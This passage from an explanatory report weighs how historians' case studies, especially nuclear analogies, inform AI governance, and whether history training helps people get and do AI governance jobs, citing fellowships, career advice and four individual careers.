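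These last few topics are close to AI governance, but most of the programme is not, and it informed decisions about how to give money away rather than AI policy.

### Comparing four technologies

A study of one episode can mistake an accident for a rule, and comparing several is one way to guard against that. Vermeer drew three themes from the histories of his four technologies. Governing a technology takes some agreement on norms, physical things need different treatment from information, and governments and companies have to work together. He then matched types of AI to these precedents:

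- AI that could do broad harm, takes great resources to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor may suit an international system like the nuclear one.
- AI that poses little risk may suit the looser arrangements of the internet.
- AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain might suit the model used for genetic engineering. Vermeer advised caution about copying the way governments handled encryption.

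This grouping is easy to use, but the same AI system can move between groups. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of scarce chips, which puts it in the first group. If someone then releases or steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can run it without repeating the training, and it belongs in the third group.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

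*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory, and sorts them by the problem they address.

The first group, which includes Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe, deals with the early years of a powerful technology. The second deals with strategy between rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), for instance, adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction and proposed that states could deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening the computing facilities needed for it. Ding (2024) studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. Sharing the more complex technologies took a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

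The third group concerns treaties and international bodies. Many authors consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most stress how poorly it would fit. Baker (2023) was more hopeful about verification and argued that it might become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and the methods were developed early. The fourth group covers safety rules within one country. It draws on nuclear power regulation for the principle that a developer must show that its risks are below a set limit, and for systems to report accidents and near misses.

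Critics object that AI is too different for any of this to carry over. A nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect and count than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and people disagree about the danger far more than they did after Hiroshima. The method also draws objections, because the nuclear age happened only once and nobody can rerun it to find out which decisions mattered.

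Hatz replied that most of these works don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how AI differs. It also provides warnings, including that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for software. And it widens the range of options people are willing to discuss, because serious governments once considered handing a decisive weapon to an international body.

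The last of these is the strongest reply. One example is enough to show that a radical proposal can become official policy, so it doesn't matter that the nuclear age happened only once. The objection is much stronger against claims about causes, such as why the Baruch Plan failed. History deserves less credit for the other two replies. A student can learn deterrence theory without knowing much about 1946, and someone who concludes that inspectors can't count software the way they count uranium is relying mostly on knowledge of software.

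Hatz's selection method also favours her conclusion. She included only works that draw explicitly on the nuclear case to offer insights for AI and that make recommendations. Someone who thought the comparison worthless would be unlikely to write one. Her review is a good guide to how researchers use the analogy, but it can't show how often the analogy misleads them.

She also noticed that early studies concentrated on the 1940s, while more recent ones look at later treaties and regulators, as AI has gone from a prospect to an industry. She suggested that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can finish their studies.

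### Has any of this changed a decision?

None of these studies comes with evidence that it changed a decision about AI. The Baruch Plan paper, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, did get attention. The *Financial Times* discussed it in an opinion article, according to GovAI's page for the paper. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, called it "exactly the kind of work people should be doing". Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) drew on the same history, reviving the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control as a possible model for new technologies.

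Hatz points out that policymakers compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they could easily have made that comparison without reading the case studies. Open Philanthropy's studies had the best chance of affecting a decision because the organization ordered them itself and had money to spend, but its list doesn't link any study to a resulting grant. Officials and funders seldom say which report changed their minds, so some studies may have had an influence that nobody recorded.

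## Does a training in history help someone get and do the job?

Historians already have most of the research skills that employers in AI governance ask for. They usually lack knowledge of AI and experience summarizing a finding on one page for someone who will act on it, but they can gain both without another degree. It is harder to say whether the training helps anyone get hired, because the evidence consists of a few job advertisements and a few careers.

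### What carries over

*AI policy and strategy research*, a career review by the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls earlier research experience the single most important qualification. It also lists the ability to pick questions worth answering, write clearly for a particular audience, make decisions on limited information and take criticism from people who disagree. Anyone who has written a history dissertation has practised much of this by choosing a question, finding sources, deciding which ones to believe and defending the result in front of specialists.

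Practice with incomplete evidence is probably more useful for this work than it sounds. Historians rarely have all the documents they want, and those that survive often come from people with something to hide. Someone studying AI companies has a similar problem, because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

Historians also explain why things changed when they did. *Does History Matter in Policy Analysis?*, a session at the American Historical Association's 2026 meeting, argued that policy analysts need this skill and aren't trained in it. An analyst should be able to spot a misuse of history and explain the flaw briefly, and should know which arrangements might change and which probably won't. The speakers were historians working in public policy schools, so they had a stake in the answer.

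Three people with history doctorates described their work at think tanks to the American Historical Association (2018). They worked at RAND, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, which have very different politics. They thought historians were better than social scientists at combining large amounts of information into a narrative.

Historians can also learn a new subject quickly, at least if Brandon Kirk Williams is typical. Williams wrote a dissertation on Cold War competition over development in India and Indonesia, then became a cybersecurity researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Williams described the move for the American Historical Association (2021), and learned the field by reading newsletters, think tank reports, and security blogs and by talking with people who worked in it. While Williams was an intern at a cybersecurity firm, the boss asked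 for research on how people had responded to technological innovation in the past, with the aim of shaping policy. AI governance researchers want something very close to this from history.

### What historians usually have to learn

The three think tank historians described what their doctorates had left out. Academic prose was little use for making Department of Defense slides, and knowing historians' debates didn't help them write a one-page memo for congressional staff. Stephanie Young of RAND, where analysts work in mixed teams on a client's problem, wished she had done more research with other people. Philip Wolgin of the Center for American Progress had to learn how other disciplines work. They also said that think tanks have no tenure and that researchers spend part of their time raising money for their own salaries.

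How much technical knowledge a person needs depends on the research question. 80,000 Hours asks for technical research skills only from people doing technical research, but it expects everyone to know about recent developments in AI. For historians, a lack of technical knowledge matters most when they compare a past case with AI. Using nuclear inspections to argue about an AI treaty requires knowing both how inspectors kept track of uranium and what an inspector could find out in a data centre. A historian who can't judge the latter has to rely on someone else for the conclusion.

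Quantitative skill is less essential. According to 80,000 Hours, some facility with data helps a lot on certain projects, but many roles don't require it. Measuring technological trends, as AI Impacts did, takes logarithms and a spreadsheet, while writing about the Baruch Plan requires little quantitative skill.

The last gap is contacts. The think tank historians said they got their jobs mainly through years of building networks, which they did while people around them treated anything other than the dissertation as a waste of time. In a comment on Vael Gates's *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a lawyer and computer scientist who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government wrote that AI policy also depends on relationships, so a newcomer without a guide can struggle even when suitable work exists.

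### Does the subject of the degree matter?

Gates has a doctorate in computational cognitive science and had spent several years looking for a way to apply it to AI safety. Gates advised social scientists to consider governance or policy but not to expect to use their background there. After nine years of studying neuroscience and cognitive science, Gates was using little of that knowledge and was confident that this was the right decision. On this view, a degree mostly indicates what a person enjoys, and employers want to hire good generalists for their reasoning, writing and judgement.

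A forum user called Levin disagreed, saying the field had plenty of open questions that economists, lawyers, historians and others could help with. When Gates asked for specific ones, Levin replied that projects on new treaties, historical analogies or military strategy break down into smaller questions, some of which need a specialist. For example, Levin thought an economist could work out much faster how far a technology firm's progress depends on the supply of research talent.

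In that example, training in economics is more useful than training in history. But a historian who specializes in the period would probably know which documents bear on the conflicting accounts of Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt.

Still, a project may need that specialist for only a few days. Grace interviewed Wellerstein about Szilárd's patent, which took much less work than becoming an expert herself. The interview gave the field a historian's knowledge without creating a job for a historian.

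Levin conceded that generalist skills are probably more important, and so was less keen on people getting doctorates in these subjects than the first comment had implied. The argument supports having some specialists available, but it doesn't show that a newcomer should train as one.

A reader of Gates's post raised a different objection, that it confused the jobs on offer with the work that needs doing. The field may need a hundred more researchers of some kind whom nobody has funded. Aird described a need of this sort in 2020, when he complained that people without historical training wrote short analyses that nobody followed up. But he named AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps as a possible exception, which suggests that careful people without a history degree can fill the need. Aird's own career also fits Gates's view. He had almost no background in academic history when he drew up his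 list of topics, and GovAI's *Team* page now lists him as AI Program Director at Longview Philanthropy.

### What GovAI has asked for since 2025

GovAI's fellowship advertisements are the best public record of what one employer wants, and the wording has changed.

| Fellowship | Fields GovAI named |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 and winter 2026 | Political science, public policy, computer science, economics, history, sociology, philosophy, law |
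| Summer 2026 and winter 2027, London research track | Public policy, political science, computer science, economics, biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies, risk management |
| Winter 2027, Washington | The same as the London list, plus engineering |

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* mentions history, and also notes that the organisation particularly wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds. *Winter Fellowship 2026* still mentions history. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* drops it, along with sociology, philosophy and law, and both *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* omit history too.

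Historians can still apply, since GovAI describes the newer list as "by no means limited to" the fields it names. Law is missing from the list too, and GovAI almost certainly still considers it relevant to regulation. The new entries are mostly problems or regions, whereas the old ones were university departments. A historian of Chinese industrial policy could apply under China studies, and a historian of biological weapons under biosecurity. A historian whose topic doesn't fit any entry now has to explain its relevance without being able to point to one in the advertisement.

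GovAI's selection criteria hardly changed. It looks for clear and even-handed research, relevant expertise, good judgement about which questions to pursue, and openness to feedback. It has no strict degree requirements. For winter 2027, applicants sent a written application, and those who advanced took a 20-minute abstract reasoning test, a paid work test and an interview. A historian can do well at most of this, as can anyone else who writes and reasons well.

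### Four careers

Jade Leung has had the most influential career of the people here who used history. Her first degree was in engineering, according to MDWiki's *Jade Leung (engineer)*. In her thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, she modelled how the state, firms and researchers pursue their interests in a technology with economic and military value, and checked the model against American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She predicted that researchers would lose political influence and that governments would take more control of AI, using tools such as export controls.

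Leung helped to found and lead GovAI and then became Governance Lead at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung* profile. She later became Chief Technology Officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and become the institute's vice-chair. She took a method from history but did not enter the field as a historian. She also arrived early enough to help build one of the field's main employers, which a newcomer can't repeat.

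Michael Bennett has a history degree from Oxford, awarded in 2011. According to his own page, *Michael Bennett*, he then completed a master's in political theory and a doctorate on democracy and the market, and spent seven years as a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer. He took part in an AI safety research programme in 2025 and a GovAI fellowship the following winter. GovAI's staff profile, *Michael Bennett*, now lists him as a research manager who helps to run the fellowships. His case is good evidence that someone from the humanities can move into AI governance in mid-career, but his decade of political philosophy probably helped him more than his history degree.

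Wm. Matthew Kennedy's career is closer to a historian's route. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Wm. Matthew Kennedy* profile describes a doctorate on the history of colonialism, international law and "scientific" governance, followed by research fellowships and a period in the technology industry, where he came to lead a small team that designed evaluations of AI systems. After that practical experience he returned to history, and since July 2025 he has been a fellow at the institute, with a project that uses the colonial past to guide how people design and govern AI.

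Waqar Zaidi has stayed in academic history. He took a physics degree before his doctorate in the history of science, technology and medicine, and is now an associate professor of history in Lahore. LUMS's *Dr. Waqar Zaidi* profile lists articles from 2011 on the international control of aviation and on atomic energy after the war, ten years before he and Dafoe published their study of the Baruch Plan. He already had the knowledge when it turned out to be needed in AI governance. This is an excellent way to contribute, but nobody could have planned to enter the field like this.

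All four succeeded, and no one has counted the people with similar degrees who tried and failed. Williams, who also succeeded, mentions setbacks, dead ends and rejections.

### The years a doctorate takes

80,000 Hours has grown no more optimistic about history as a career since 2020. Its *Historian of large societal trends, inflection points, progress, or collapse* is labelled "sometimes recommended" and warns that the path is exceptionally competitive. The 2020 warnings about weak fallback options and the preference for an economics doctorate still stand. Jobs outside universities exist but are hard to get because they require strong research skills, a good knowledge of effective altruism and an unusual way of thinking. 80,000 Hours based this assessment on a shallow investigation, whereas it investigated AI policy research in depth.

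The time a doctorate takes may be the bigger problem. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described three possible scenarios in a May 2026 interview with the organisation. In the fastest, AI systems can do AI research within a couple of years, and general-purpose AI can do most work by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls, perhaps for decades. Bennett finished his master's in 2012 and his doctorate in 2017. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032, which is too late for the first scenario and about when AI research becomes automated in the second.

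Todd thought young people should often prepare for the second future rather than rush, because someone with ten years in government might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate. This is a good argument for building up experience, but it favours working close to where decisions are made over archival research.

AI could also take over part of the work. Todd expects systems that can do almost any job a person can do on a computer, and much historical research for AI governance is reading published books and summarising them for busy people. Interviewing people and reading papers that nobody has scanned will probably take longer to automate.

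### Ways in

The easiest test is to write and publish a short case study. 80,000 Hours suggests starting a blog and sharing it with people whose judgement the writer respects. It advises against spending much longer on solo research if the writer has had no encouragement after a month or so. Following up one of the quick analyses Aird complained about would make a sensible first project, and the result can serve as a writing sample.

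A fellowship supplies the contacts and the knowledge of AI that a history department doesn't. GovAI pays London fellows £12,000 for three months and Washington fellows $21,000. The deadline for summer 2027 is 22 November 2026. The London deadline for winter 2027 was in July, so the next winter round may well close in mid-2027. GovAI also runs an applied track for people who don't want a research job. It says that operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals are among those in most demand.

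Commissioned studies suit historians who already have a reputation in a subject, as Soskis and Rubinson did when Open Philanthropy hired them. Relying on commissions is a poor plan for a beginner, who has no record for a funder to look at.

The remaining option is to get a policy post first and apply historical training there. Coopersmith, a historian of technology interviewed by Texas A&M (2025), argues that universities should train history graduate students for such posts. The Horizon Fellowship, which places people in American government, teaches some of the skills and knowledge they lack. Before their placements, fellows spend three months in part-time remote training on how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). Students can also start during a doctorate, as Williams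 did by taking two paid internships, one at RAND, and writing two short articles for the *Washington Post*.
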